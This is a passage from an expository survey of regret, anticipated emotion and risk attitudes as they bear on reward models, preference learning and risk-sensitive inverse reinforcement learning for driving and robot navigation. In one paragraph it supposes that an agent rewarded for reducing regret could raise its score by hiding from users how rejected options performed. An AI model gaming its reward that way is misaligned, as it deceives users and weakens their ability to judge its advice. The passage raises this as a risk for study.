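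People may also care about feedback because they are curious. In *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences*, Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues (2026) ran seven experiments with 540 people in total to find out why feedback affects risk-taking. In the first two, participants chose between a sure number of points and a gamble with a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of winning 40 or 60 points. They faced each problem ten times in a row with feedback and ten times without. The feedback showed only the result of the option they had chosen.

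In the first experiment, feedback made the odds of choosing the gamble 1.86 times as high. Feedback did not make people choose the option with the higher average payoff any more often, which counts against the explanation that they learned from the results. The timing also counts against it. Participants in the first experiment found out whether a block had feedback only after their first choice, and the effect began with the second. In the second experiment, Nasioulas and colleagues told participants in advance, and the effect appeared from the first choice, before anyone had seen a result.

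When people see only the result of their own choice, they have to pick the gamble to find out how it turns out. Nasioulas and colleagues attribute the extra risk-taking in this case to curiosity. When people see the results of both options, they find out what they missed even if they choose the sure one, and Nasioulas and colleagues attribute the effect in this case to anticipated regret.

Curiosity does not easily explain the results of Zeelenberg's team. Some participants were going to see the riskier gamble's result whichever gamble they chose, so curious people would have chosen the safer one to learn both results. Instead, these participants shifted toward the riskier gamble.

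### Whether splitting events explains the evidence

The evidence from payoffs alone is less certain. Loomes and Sugden (1987), in *Testing for Regret and Disappointment in Choice under Uncertainty*, noted that most experiments on violations of expected utility were designed with the conventional theory in mind. They ran one to test regret and disappointment directly. Other experiments changed which payoffs the options gave in the same event, while keeping each option's overall chances the same. People's choices changed, apparently as regret theory predicts.

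Starmer and Sugden (1993), in *Testing for Juxtaposition and Event-Splitting Effects*, showed that these experiments had a flaw, because rearranging payoffs often also splits an event into parts. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if someone draws a ball numbered 1 to 40 out of 100. A table could show this as one column, or as two columns for balls 1 to 20 and 21 to 40. The chance of winning is 40% either way, but people tend to give the $10 more weight when it appears twice. When Starmer and Sugden tested the effects of rearranging and splitting separately, they found that splitting caused most of the apparent regret effects.

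A further experiment in Humphrey's *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects?* (1995) supported this conclusion. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden had also observed cycles in the direction regret theory predicts, but Humphrey later described event-splitting and the framing of the problems as possible explanations for those too. The cycle between A, B and C would be a cleaner test, because each payoff appears in exactly one state of every option.

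Bleichrodt and colleagues responded by measuring $Q$ directly, using choices that event-splitting could not affect. They began with the trade-off method, which finds amounts of money equally spaced in utility. The method works whether or not a person feels regret, because $Q$ gives two utility differences the same value only if they are equal. For the median participant, the amounts rose from €200 to €1,220 in five steps, the first of which was to €390, so utility was nearly linear in money.

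The next step compares a large difference in utility with a small one. Suppose a person's utilities for €200, €400 and €600 are equally spaced. One option pays €600 if an event happens and €200 otherwise, while the other pays €200 if it happens and €400 otherwise. The first option is better by two intervals if the event happens and worse by one if it does not. Without regret, the person is indifferent when the event has a probability of one third. If $Q$ squares the differences, that probability falls to one fifth. Neither option pays the same amount in both events.

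Among 82 students in Rotterdam, $Q$ mostly rose more than proportionally, as regret theory requires. Bleichrodt and colleagues also found some deviations from the theory, which they suggested were due to rules of thumb and reference points.

This answers the objection about event-splitting, but the second step assumes that people use the stated probabilities without weighting them. Someone who feels no regret and weights probabilities by Tversky and Kahneman's formula for gains would be indifferent in the example at a probability of about 24%. Under this method, that would look like regret aversion, with $Q$ rising roughly as the difference to the power 1.64. The feedback experiments avoid this problem because the odds are the same whether or not people expect to see the other result, so they are stronger evidence that anticipated regret affects choices.

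### Ratings of emotion and the choices people make

All these experiments infer emotions from choices. Mellers, Schwartz, Ho and Ritov (1997), in *Decision Affect Theory*, asked about the feelings themselves. Participants saw the outcomes of gambles and rated how disappointed or elated they felt. Reactions depended on what else could have happened and were stronger when the outcome was surprising. In simplified form, the feeling after receiving $x$ when the alternative was $y$ is

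$$u(x)+g\big(u(x)-u(y)\big)(1-s),$$

where $s$ is how likely the person thought $x$ was, and $g$ converts the comparison into elation or disappointment. If $u$ is the money and $g$ halves the difference, winning $10 instead of nothing at a 10% chance produces a feeling of 14.5. Winning $12 at a 90% chance produces only 12.6. Mellers and colleagues did find that a smaller, surprising win could please people more than a larger, expected one.

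In *Emotion-Based Choice* (1999), Mellers, Schwartz and Ritov extended the theory to choices between gambles, adding a similar term for the result of the rejected gamble. They predicted that people would choose the gamble with the highest average pleasure, with each possible feeling weighted by its probability, and this rule described the choices well. A reinforcement-learning algorithm does something close to this with a reward model, but in the rule for gambles the score is a predicted feeling.

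The emotions people expect to feel after a choice are difficult to separate from those they feel while making it. Grimani and colleagues asked 311 American adults to choose between hypothetical sure amounts and gambles with prizes of $100 to $400. When the sure amount was larger, people felt better about choosing it and expected to feel better afterwards, by almost the same amount. For gambles, each extra $100 in the prize raised people's rating of how they felt about choosing the gamble by 0.12 points on a scale from −4 to 4, but lowered their rating of how they expected to feel afterwards by 0.07. This may be because a larger prize makes the gamble more exciting but also makes losing more painful.

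In this study and a second one with real payoffs of up to $40, both kinds of emotion explained part of the effect of money on choices involving sure amounts, and present feelings explained more. But participants rated their emotions after each choice, so they may have adjusted the ratings to justify it.

A person's general mood also matters. In *Chasing emotional losses*, Bennett, Fulton and Forbes (2024) had 853 people choose between cards in a task based partly on the 1997 experiments and report their current mood 56 times. People took more risks when their mood was worse, and those who were unhappier on average also took more risks. Bennett and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to feel better by winning. Earlier studies found effects in both directions, so the result may not hold for other tasks. If it does, the same annotator could give different answers about the same gamble depending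 on how the session was going.

### Errors in predicting feelings

People who base choices on the feelings they expect can be wrong about those feelings. Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004), in *Looking Forward to Looking Backward*, compared predicted regret with the regret people reported after a disappointment. Students expected to feel more regret after narrowly losing a contest than after clearly losing it, but they overestimated the difference. Subway passengers made a similar mistake about narrowly missing a train. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that people are better at avoiding self-blame than they realise, and so may pay unnecessarily to protect themselves from regret.

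*Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues, 2006) found a similar mistake about losses. People predicted that losing money in a gambling task would affect them more than winning the same amount. When they gambled, losing hurt less than they had predicted. They had expected to dwell on their losses and had not foreseen how easily they would explain them away.

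These studies involved missed trains and small sums of money. People can't easily explain away the loss of their savings or the result of a bad medical decision, so their forecasts about such events could be more accurate, or wrong in the other direction. Still, the results make it risky to treat a forecast of a feeling as a measurement of it.

### Training a reward model on expected feelings

No well-known reward model learns from ratings of anticipated emotion, although a small or recent attempt may exist. Reward models are usually trained on comparisons of finished behaviour. The payments that Whitfill and Slocum collected measured how much people valued a better response, not how they expected to feel about it.

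A reward model could be built to predict how people would feel about the result of a choice. Annotators could see an option, its odds, the rejected alternative and one possible result, and rate how they would feel. A developer would fit the model's score to these ratings and train an agent to raise the average score. The inputs would also need to include whether the person would learn the rejected option's result, since that affects the regret they can expect.

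If the ratings were accurate forecasts of what people feel, the agent would take real regret and disappointment into account. If people exaggerate, it would protect them too much. For example, the person who expects each unit of disappointment to subtract 0.6 from an outcome's value values an even chance of 100 or 0 at 40. If each unit actually subtracts 0.3, the gamble is worth 47.5 in terms of what the person will feel, yet the agent would give it up for a sure 41. The person might well have made the same choice, so the agent would predict their decisions well but their later feelings poorly. More ratings of the same kind would only reproduce the exaggeration more precisely. Developers could instead ask people how they feel after the consequences are known, although such reports have their own biases.

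The feedback experiments raise a more troubling possibility, that an agent rewarded for reducing regret could raise its score by keeping people from finding out what they missed, rather than by making better choices. For example, an investment assistant could stop showing how rejected funds had performed. Its ratings would improve, but the user would be less able to judge its advice.

### Preference models that allow cycles

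Some models can represent cyclic preferences, though researchers usually developed them for reasons unrelated to regret. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a model that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that people prefer one response to the other. The model does not have to calculate this probability from a separate score for each response, so it can predict a 70% chance that people prefer A to B, a 70% chance that they prefer B to C, and a 70% chance that they prefer C to A.

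With no score to maximise, Munos and colleagues instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, a policy that always chose A would lose to C 70% of the time. The equilibrium is to choose A, B and C with equal probability, which wins exactly half the time against any policy. Their algorithm approaches such a policy by training the language model against a mixture of its current version and the original one.

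Comparing every pair directly becomes expensive, since 100 responses have 4,950 pairs but only 100 scores. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley–Terry Models*, reduce the cost by giving each response a list of numbers and calculating preferences from the lists. In the simplest case there are two numbers per response, and the preference for $a$ over $b$ depends on

$$a_1b_2-a_2b_1.$$

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, as it should. If three responses are placed at equal distances around a circle, each beats the next by the same margin, so this small model represents the whole cycle.

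These models have no single measure of quality, so a developer can ask how often one response is preferred to another, but not how good a response is by itself. A 70% chance of being preferred also doesn't measure how much the difference matters. At equilibrium, the choice of response may be random, which is harmless for two jokes but awkward for a medical assistant that could recommend a different treatment to the same patient each time.

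Preference data can contain cycles even without regret, because pooling annotators who are each consistent can produce them. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. A pairwise model fits this cycle as readily as one caused by a single person's regret, and we can't tell from the comparisons alone which cause produced it.

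To represent regret, a pairwise model would also need information that preference data rarely contain. If its inputs list only the possible payoffs and their probabilities, the three gambles A, B and C have identical inputs, and the model has to predict 50% for every pair. It can reproduce the cycle only if the inputs show what each gamble pays in each state of the world.

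## Driving and robot navigation: separating values from risk attitudes

A driver who slows down in case the car ahead brakes does not know what will happen, whereas someone comparing two finished clips already knows what happened in each. The driver's behaviour therefore depends on their attitude to risk as well as on how bad a collision would be. Roboticists can record such behaviour without asking anyone about gambles, but it is hard to work out how much of the driver's caution comes from each source.

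### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a reward function and an algorithm finds behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts with a record of someone's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would make this behaviour the best choice.

For driving, the reward might be a weighted sum of features such as the gap to the car in front, the smoothness of the ride and distance from the edge of the road. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, calculates how a driver with those weights would behave, and adjusts them to bring the prediction closer to the recorded driving. Many versions allow for the driver's mistakes by assuming that the chance of an action rises exponentially with its value, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from two options to many.

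To predict behaviour, the algorithm also needs a rule for dealing with chance. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most models use the expected return, which treats the person as risk-neutral. If a driver is cautious, such an algorithm can reproduce the caution only by changing the reward, for example by penalising collisions more than the driver would.

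### Conditional value at risk and coherent risk measures

A risk measure turns an uncertain cost into a single number. The average cost is one risk measure, and conditional value at risk is a more cautious one. At level $\alpha$, it is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. For a cost $Z$ that varies continuously,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\mathbb{E}\left[Z \mid Z\ge v_{1-\alpha}\right],$$

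where $v_{1-\alpha}$ is the threshold above which the worst cases lie.

Suppose a hospital robot takes 10 seconds to cross a corridor on 80 trips out of 100, 20 seconds on 15 trips, and 100 seconds on the other 5. The average is 16 seconds. The worst 20% of trips average 40 seconds, the worst 10% average 60, and the worst 5% average 100. Lowering $\alpha$, the share of worst trips being averaged, makes the measure more cautious. At an $\alpha$ of 100%, the measure equals the ordinary average.

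Conditional value at risk belongs to a family called coherent risk measures, which Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, use to model drivers. Every member of the family satisfies four conditions:

- A plan that never costs more than another, whatever happens, is never riskier.
- Adding a fixed cost to every outcome raises the risk by exactly that cost.
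- Multiplying every cost by the same positive number multiplies the risk by that number.
- The risk of two uncertain costs combined is never more than the sum of their separate risks.

These conditions are equivalent to a simple procedure. The person has a set of probability distributions in mind, calculates the average cost under each, and uses the highest:

$$\rho(Z)=\max_{q\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_q[Z].$$

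Singh and colleagues call the set $\mathcal{P}$ the risk envelope. For conditional value at risk at the 10% level, it contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than ten times as likely as it really is. The worst of these for the hospital robot gives a 50% chance to the 100-second trip and a 50% chance to the 20-second trip, so the average is again 60 seconds. The envelope contains only the true distribution for a risk-neutral person, and every possible distribution for someone who always prepares for the worst.

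An envelope can also represent uncertainty about the odds themselves. In a thought experiment by Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn whether red or black wins. No single belief about the second urn can explain both choices, because its 100 balls would have to include fewer than 50 red and fewer than 50 black. Someone who considers a range of mixtures and judges each bet by its worst case would make both choices.

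Coherent risk measures also cannot represent reference points or loss aversion, because adding a fixed amount to every outcome never changes which plan is preferable. Multiplying all the stakes by 20 does not change it either, although Holt and Laury found that people were more cautious when real stakes were 20 times as large.

### A driving game with ten participants

Singh and colleagues tested their method in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Ten participants had to follow a lead car that drove erratically, staying as close as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the lead car began a new manoeuvre at random, with a 30% chance each of carrying on, accelerating or slowing down, and a 10% chance of changing lanes. Participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. After about a minute of practice, each participant drove for one minute to provide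 training data and another minute to test the predictions.

The fitted model has a set of weights on six costs, including getting too close, falling too far behind and accelerating jerkily. It also has a risk envelope, which in this experiment is a lowest and a highest probability for each of the leader's random manoeuvres. The model assumes that drivers plan about three seconds ahead, through two of these manoeuvres, and usually choose a path whose average cost is low even under the worst probabilities in the envelope. An algorithm then finds the weights and probability limits that make the recorded driving most likely. Singh and colleagues compared this model with one that has the same costs and planning horizon but uses the true probabilities.

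The risk-sensitive model predicted every participant's following distance better, with errors 2.6% to 22.0% lower and 10.6% lower on average. The largest gain was for a driver who stayed about six car lengths behind. In this driver's envelope, the chance of the leader slowing down ranged from roughly 50% to 85%, far above the true 30%. The smallest gain was for a driver who followed at about three car lengths and whose envelope showed no clear distortion.

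Another participant's results show how a risk-neutral model can make an attitude to risk look like a value. The risk-neutral fit gave this driver a weight of 0.19 on getting too close and 0.23 on falling behind. When Singh and colleagues allowed for the driver's attitude to risk, the weights were 0.07 and 0.64. Relative to falling behind, getting too close therefore looked about seven times as important in the risk-neutral fit as in the risk-sensitive one. The risk-sensitive model predicted this driver's following distance 13.3% better.

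These numbers make the envelope look easier to interpret than it is. For the same driver, it assigned a low probability to the leader slowing down but a wide range of probabilities to the leader speeding up. Singh and colleagues attribute the driver's early braking to this uncertainty, but someone who thought the leader might speed up would have no obvious reason to brake. Nobody told participants the odds, so it is also possible that a driver who seems to overweight the risk of the leader slowing down believes that it happens more often than it does.

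The test minute used the same game and probabilities as the training minute. The improvement therefore shows that the richer model describes these drivers better, but not that it separates their values from their risk attitudes well enough to predict how they would drive on a different road.

### Simulated ride-sharing passengers

*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) uses prospect theory's value function instead of a risk envelope. It models a passenger in Washington, D.C. who can accept the current price of a ride or wait three minutes in case it falls. The price changes and travel times come from real Uber data, but the passengers are simulated, so the experiment tests whether the method can recover preferences built into the simulation.

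In their model, the value of an action is the number $z$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}\left[v(Y-z)\right]=0,$$

where $Y$ is the uncertain result and $v$ is the value function. Results above $z$ count as gains and results below it as losses. If losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains and both halves of the value function are straight lines, an even chance of 100 or 0 is worth about 31, because a gain of 69 then balances a loss of 31. The reference point depends on the gamble itself, as it does in disappointment theory.

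The method closely reproduced the simulated passengers' behaviour. In the cases Ratliff and Mazumdar report, the learned probability of taking a ride differed from the true probability by about 1.3 percentage points or less on average.

Ratliff and Mazumdar also deliberately fitted the wrong model to a robot-like agent that moves around a grid. The agent had a prospect-theory value function, which curves one way for gains and the other way for losses. They fitted an exponential function, which can only curve one way. The error in the agent's predicted behaviour rose from 1.5% to 5.4%, but the fitted function still reproduced the agent's most likely path. Someone who looked only at that path would not have noticed that the model of the agent's risk attitude was wrong.

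### Robots that expect their partners to be cautious

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of predicting people's choices: cumulative prospect theory and a "noisy rational" model. The noisy rational model assumes that people usually choose the option with the higher average reward but sometimes make mistakes. When most people choose the option with the lower average, the closest this model can get is to predict an even split.

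One study asked 30 people to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would cost $500, while stopping would make them late and cost them a smaller fine. Most people stopped when the light had a 95% chance of turning red, which was the better choice on average. Most also stopped when the chance was only 5%, although accelerating was better on average. The two models fitted the first case equally well, but the prospect-theory model fitted the second much better.

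In another study, people could build a stable tower of cups for 20 points or try for 105 points with an unstable one that collapsed 80% of the time. The unstable tower was worth 21 points on average, but 84% of 50 online participants chose the stable one. Kwon and colleagues tested both models on the same choices they had used to fit them. The prospect-theory model has several more parameters, so it was almost certain to match a single percentage.

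The tower results are not strong evidence for prospect theory in particular. Under expected utility theory with a power function, any exponent below 0.97 makes the stable tower the better choice. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, prospect theory predicts the opposite choice, because it overweights the 20% chance of success and makes the unstable tower worth about 23 points. Participants had learned the odds from videos in which one unstable tower out of five stayed up, and people who learn from experience often give rare events less weight. They may also have disliked seeing a tower fall, which would reflect their values rather than their attitude to risk.

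Kwon and colleagues then tested a robot arm with ten people in a laboratory. With the noisy rational model, the robot predicted that people would build the unstable tower and reached for the cups they would need. But people built the stable one in 75% of trials, so the robot often got in their way and had to change course. With the prospect-theory model, the pair finished sooner and the robot's arm travelled a shorter distance. Participants also rated the work as more efficient, though their preference for this robot fell just short of statistical significance. The benefit came from predicting the stable tower, which a robot that only counted earlier choices would also have done.

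A maze game with 17 players was a better test of the theory, because Kwon and colleagues fitted each player's parameters in one maze and tested them in another. The prospect-theory model predicted the new choices better overall. In the test maze, 12 players gave up a sure 2 points for a 5% chance of 25. Yet 15 of the 17 also rejected a path that usually gave 1.6 points but had a 5% chance of losing 8.4, in favor of one that gave 0.9 or slightly more. Both choices have the lower average, but the first takes a risk and the second avoids one. Overweighting a 5% chance explains both, since it makes an unlikely win more attractive and an unlikely loss more frightening.

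### What a hidden risk attitude does to a learned reward

To see what happens when a learner ignores this overweighting, suppose a robot can take a direct route, A, or a detour, B. The direct route is worth 10 if all goes well and −100 if the robot hits someone, which happens 1% of the time. The detour is always worth 8. The direct route averages 8.9, so a risk-neutral user prefers it.

Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, simulate users who follow cumulative prospect theory. With their standard parameters, the 1% chance of a collision gets a weight of 5.7% and the 99% chance of success a weight of 94%. The values of the two routes are then

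$$V(A)=0.941\times 7.59-0.057\times 129.5\approx -0.2,\qquad V(B)=8^{0.88}\approx 6.2,$$

so this user clearly prefers the detour.

A learner that assumes expected utility, with the reward itself as the utility, cannot attribute this choice to the weight of the 1% chance. If it knows that the two routes are otherwise worth 10 and 8, the only thing left to change is the cost of a collision, $C$. For the detour to be better,

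$$0.99\times 10-0.01\,C<8,$$

which requires a collision cost above 190, although the user's true cost is 100.

One choice gives only this lower limit. If the learner also found the sure amount that the user considers as good as the direct route, it could calculate an exact cost. The answer depends on how likely a collision is:

| Chance of a collision | Sure amount as good as route A | Collision cost the learner infers |
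|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.6 | about 4,400 |
| 1% | −0.1 | about 1,000 |
| 10% | −9.3 | about 180 |
| 50% | −38.7 | about 87 |

The user's values are the same in every row. The inferred cost falls as the event becomes more likely because, in prospect theory, people overweight rare events the most. At 50%, the inferred cost is slightly too low.

Suppose a developer trains the robot where collisions have a 1% chance, and the learner estimates the value of a collision at −1,000. In a crowded station where the chance is 10%, this error would make the robot far too cautious. It would value the direct route at −91 and accept a certain loss of 50 to avoid it, while the user would accept a loss of only about 9. In a quiet corridor where the chance is 0.1%, the same error would make the robot too bold. It would value the direct route at about 9 and take it, while the user would still prefer the detour's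 sure 8.

### Learning from simulated users with prospect-theory preferences

Tung and colleagues tested whether a learner can avoid this error by estimating the user's attitude to risk along with the reward. They simulated a robot moving among pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. In each scene it could go forward, slow down, stop, turn left or right, or veer forward to either side. They simulated each of these seven actions 50 times, with the pedestrians moving differently each time. In each run they measured how close the robot came to a pedestrian, how far it made pedestrians deviate, its progress towards the goal, the smoothness of its path and the number of collisions.

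The simulated users compared two actions using the full spread of results from each, not one finished clip of each, so their answers contain some information about risk. Some users had expected-utility preferences with linear utility. The others followed cumulative prospect theory, either with Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values or with a more extreme set in which losses weigh three times as much as gains.

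Tung and colleagues gave these comparisons to two learners. Both used the Bradley–Terry model, but one assumed expected utility while the other estimated the prospect-theory parameters together with the reward weights. The researchers then measured each learner's "action regret" in scenes it had not seen. Action regret is a form of shortfall regret, not the emotion, and is the difference in value to the user between the user's choice of action and the learner's.

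The expected-utility learner did better when the user was risk-neutral, because the prospect-theory learner had to estimate extra parameters it did not need and so learned less from the same number of comparisons. When the user followed prospect theory, the prospect-theory learner kept improving with more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner levelled off at a higher regret because its assumption about the user was wrong.

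The experiment used only simulated users. They followed exactly the kind of formula that the better learner assumed, so the experiment shows what happens if people behave as cumulative prospect theory predicts, but does not test whether they do. Tung and colleagues call the results preliminary and leave tests with people to future work. Low regret also does not prove that the learner has separated values from risk attitude, because regret measures how well it chooses actions, and it could choose the right ones without having found the right weights.

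The users are also more extreme than the label "Tversky and Kahneman" implies. Tung and colleagues put Tversky and Kahneman's values of 0.61 and 0.69 into a different weighting function, proposed by Prelec:

$$w(p)=e^{-(-\ln p)^{\gamma}}.$$

The same parameter value produces a different curve in each function. A 1% chance of a loss has a weight of 5.7% under Prelec's function and 4.0% under Tversky and Kahneman's, and a 0.1% chance has weights of 2.2% and 0.8%, respectively. In the two-route example, the user prefers the detour under either function, but the inferred collision costs would differ. The comparison between the learners is probably less affected, because the prospect-theory learner estimates these parameters itself.

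Fifty simulations are also a small sample for studying rare collisions. If an action has a 1% chance of causing a collision, there is a 61% chance that none of its 50 runs will include one. If any run does, the estimated chance will be at least 2%. Few real users would watch 100 short clips to answer one question. A written summary of the odds would be quicker, but it could change their answers because of the description–experience gap.

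### Why one environment is not enough

Even with a correct model of how people treat risk, behaviour in a single environment may not reveal what they value. Three people could all take the detour when the true chance of a collision is 1%:

- Ana is risk-neutral and knows the odds, but a collision costs her 200.
- Ben is risk-neutral and a collision costs him 100, but he thinks that it is twice as likely as it is.
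- Chloe knows the odds and a collision costs her 100, but she weights probabilities and losses like the simulated user.

The same choice, however often it is repeated, is consistent with all three, but changing the environment separates them. If the chance of a collision falls to 0.5%, Ana and Ben take the direct route, while Chloe still takes the detour. If the choice is between a certain collision and a certain loss of 150, Ana accepts the loss, while Ben and Chloe prefer the collision. Mistaken beliefs and probability weighting cannot affect this second choice because both outcomes are certain.

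The driving game raised the same problem, because in a single decision a driver's costs are multiplied by the probabilities of the leader's manoeuvres. If a collision is the only cost in some event, doubling its cost has the same effect as doubling the event's probability. Singh and colleagues can estimate the two separately only because they assume that the same cost weights apply whatever the leader does. For example, a penalty for jerky driving matters during all four manoeuvres.

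Lazzati and Metelli study an easier version of the problem, in which the observer already knows the reward and the probabilities. The person maximises the expected utility of the total reward, and the observer has to find only the utility function. They prove that many utility functions can still fit the person's behaviour in one environment, and that some of them predict the wrong behaviour when the probabilities change.

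Suppose someone takes a sure 50 over an even chance of 100 or 0. Power utility functions with exponents of 0.5 and 0.9 both explain the choice. But if the chance of winning rises to 60%, only a person with an exponent of 0.9 gambles. Observing the person's choices at several different odds narrows the range of possible exponents, which is how a laboratory price list works. Lazzati and Metelli show that demonstrations from several environments help in the same way.

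The remedy works only if a person's values and attitudes to risk stay the same from one environment to the next. Pedroni and colleagues found that people's measured risk attitudes varied widely between laboratory tasks, so a robot that combined data on a person's driving and their behaviour in a warehouse might be averaging two different attitudes. Telling people the odds removes some of the uncertainty about their beliefs, but it also changes the task, because they learn the odds from a description instead of from experience.

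### Why prospect theory is hard to optimise step by step

After a developer models the user's attitude to risk, the robot still has to plan with that model. Standard reinforcement learning keeps planning manageable by working backwards. It finds the best last action in each state, uses the result to find the best action one step earlier, and continues back to the start. This works because averaging the expected rewards from each possible next state, weighted by probability, gives the overall expected reward, and because rewards already received do not affect which action is best now.

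A curved utility function for total reward breaks the second of these conditions. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of someone who can take a certain €50 or gamble for €150 or nothing. Many people would gamble if they already had €1,000 but take the €50 if they had nothing. The best action therefore depends on how much the person has earned so far, even though the options are the same. An algorithm can include the running total in the state, but the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

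Probability weighting violates the other condition. Under Tversky and Kahneman's function for gains, a 1% chance has a weight of 5.5%. If the same win requires two successes in a row, each with a 10% chance, the overall chance is still 1%, but weighting each step separately gives 18.6% × 18.6%, or 3.5%. The value of a plan then depends on how many steps the developer divides it into.

It can also make people abandon their own plans. Suppose a person has a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where they choose between a sure 40 and an 80% chance of 60. At the start, the options amount to a 25% chance of 40 and a 20% chance of 60, and a person with the median parameters prefers the 20% chance of 60. If they reach the second stage, they prefer the sure 40. A method that works backwards from the final stage would therefore select the sure 40, even though the person initially planned to take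 the chance of 60.

Singh and colleagues, like Ratliff and Mazumdar, avoid this problem by applying the risk attitude again at every step. Their planning algorithms can then work backwards from the last step, but the risk attitude no longer applies to the final outcome as a whole. Under Ratliff and Mazumdar's rule, with losses weighing 2.25 times as much as gains, a 25% chance of 100 is worth 12.9 if one draw decides it and 9.5 if it requires winning two coin tosses in a row. A model that replans more often can therefore seem more cautious even with the same parameters.

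Ratliff and Mazumdar also changed the value function. With an exponent below 1, the curve becomes infinitely steep at the reference point, so tiny changes near it can disrupt the calculation. They replaced it with a slightly shifted curve whose slope stays finite there, which made learning faster and more reliable.

The alternative is to judge complete runs. A policy-gradient method tries out a policy many times, estimates how small changes to the policy's parameters would affect its overall score, and moves them in the direction that raises the score. For prospect theory, the developer sorts the runs from best to worst and weights each by its rank. If all the returns are gains, the $i$-th best of $N$ runs receives

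$$w\!\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)-w\!\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right).$$

This matches the theory's treatment of the whole distribution, but makes the estimate noisy. With 50 runs, the best run gets 8.1% of the weight instead of 2%, so one lucky run can change the direction of the update. The method may also settle on a policy that is better than similar policies but worse than a very different one.

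## The delivery-task experiments: regret as a model of human comparisons

A reward model can misrepresent people's preferences even when outcomes are certain. In its usual form, the Bradley–Terry model assumes that people compare two clips by the total reward in each. But each clip is part of a longer run, and people may also care about the state the agent ends up in. Knox and colleagues, who devised the safe-or-gamble task, proposed that people compare clips by how good the decisions in them are, and tested this with a simple delivery game.

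### A car near a wall

Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts in a safe position and drives at the wall, and the clip ends just before an unavoidable crash. In the second, the car starts on course for a crash, scrapes the wall and gets away.

Suppose a scrape has a reward of −5, a crash has a reward of −100, and everything else has a reward of 0. The first clip has a partial return of 0, because the crash hasn't happened yet, and the second has a partial return of −5. The partial-return model, which puts these two sums into the Bradley–Terry formula, predicts that 99% of people will prefer the clip of the car about to crash.

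The regret model also takes account of how the situation changed during the clip. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return that any policy could achieve from state $s$. If every action has a certain result, the regret of a segment with partial return $R$ is

$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\big(R+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big),$$

which is the best total available at the start minus the best total still available at the end, counting the rewards collected on the way. The first car could have avoided any cost but now faces a cost of 100, so its regret is 100. The second car could not have done better than a scrape, so its regret is 0. The regret model puts these numbers into the same formula, a logistic curve, with lower regret being better:

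$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}_2-\text{regret}_1)}}.$$

It predicts that almost everyone will prefer the second clip.

When chance plays a part, Knox and colleagues use a more general formula. If $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and making the best choices afterwards, then

$$\text{regret}=\sum_t \big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

This version ignores luck. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a one in 1,000 chance of paying $1,000. It loses $1 on average, so buying it has a regret of 1 whether or not it wins. The simpler formula would give the winner a regret of −998, as if buying the ticket had been a good decision.

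The two preference models agree when each action has only one possible result and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. They disagree about segments that cover only part of a task. In chess, for example, if the only reward comes at the end of the game, every segment from the middle has a partial return of 0, even one in which a player loses a queen for nothing.

### The delivery task

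To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and taught them to steer a delivery van around a grid of streets. An episode ended when the van reached its destination, which earned $50, or hit a sheep, which cost $50. Each move cost $1 on an ordinary road or $2 on brick. Some squares held a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that cost $1. The instructions expressed rewards as these dollar amounts, but participants were paid a flat $5.

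After practising on small maps, each participant saw the 10 by 10 grid used in the main task and compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. Participants could prefer either clip, call them equally good or answer "can't tell". Knox and colleagues discarded the "can't tell" answers. They had designed the game so that people would easily notice bad driving but find it hard to work out the best route from most squares.

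Of the 143 participants, Knox and colleagues excluded 58 who did poorly on questions about the rules and another 35 who at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. This left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Neither preference model easily explains a preference for hitting sheep, so the remaining answers are probably more orderly than those of ordinary annotators.

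### How well the models predicted people's answers

Because the participants had learned the rewards, Knox and colleagues could calculate the partial return and the regret of every clip. After fitting only a scaling factor, they measured how well each model predicted the answers. They also tested a more flexible model with separate weights for the value of the starting state, the partial return and the value of the final state.

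| Model | Average loss on new comparisons |
|---|---|
| Always predicts 50% | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |
| Separate weights | 0.55 |

The regret model did better than partial return, but neither predicted individual answers well. A model that always gave the chosen clip a probability of 54% would have a loss of 0.62, and one that always gave it 56% would have a loss of about 0.57. Some of the loss is unavoidable, since an answer of "equally good" adds at least 0.69 under any of these models. Knox and colleagues also chose many pairs because the two models disagreed on them, so the gap between the models might be smaller for clips chosen at random.

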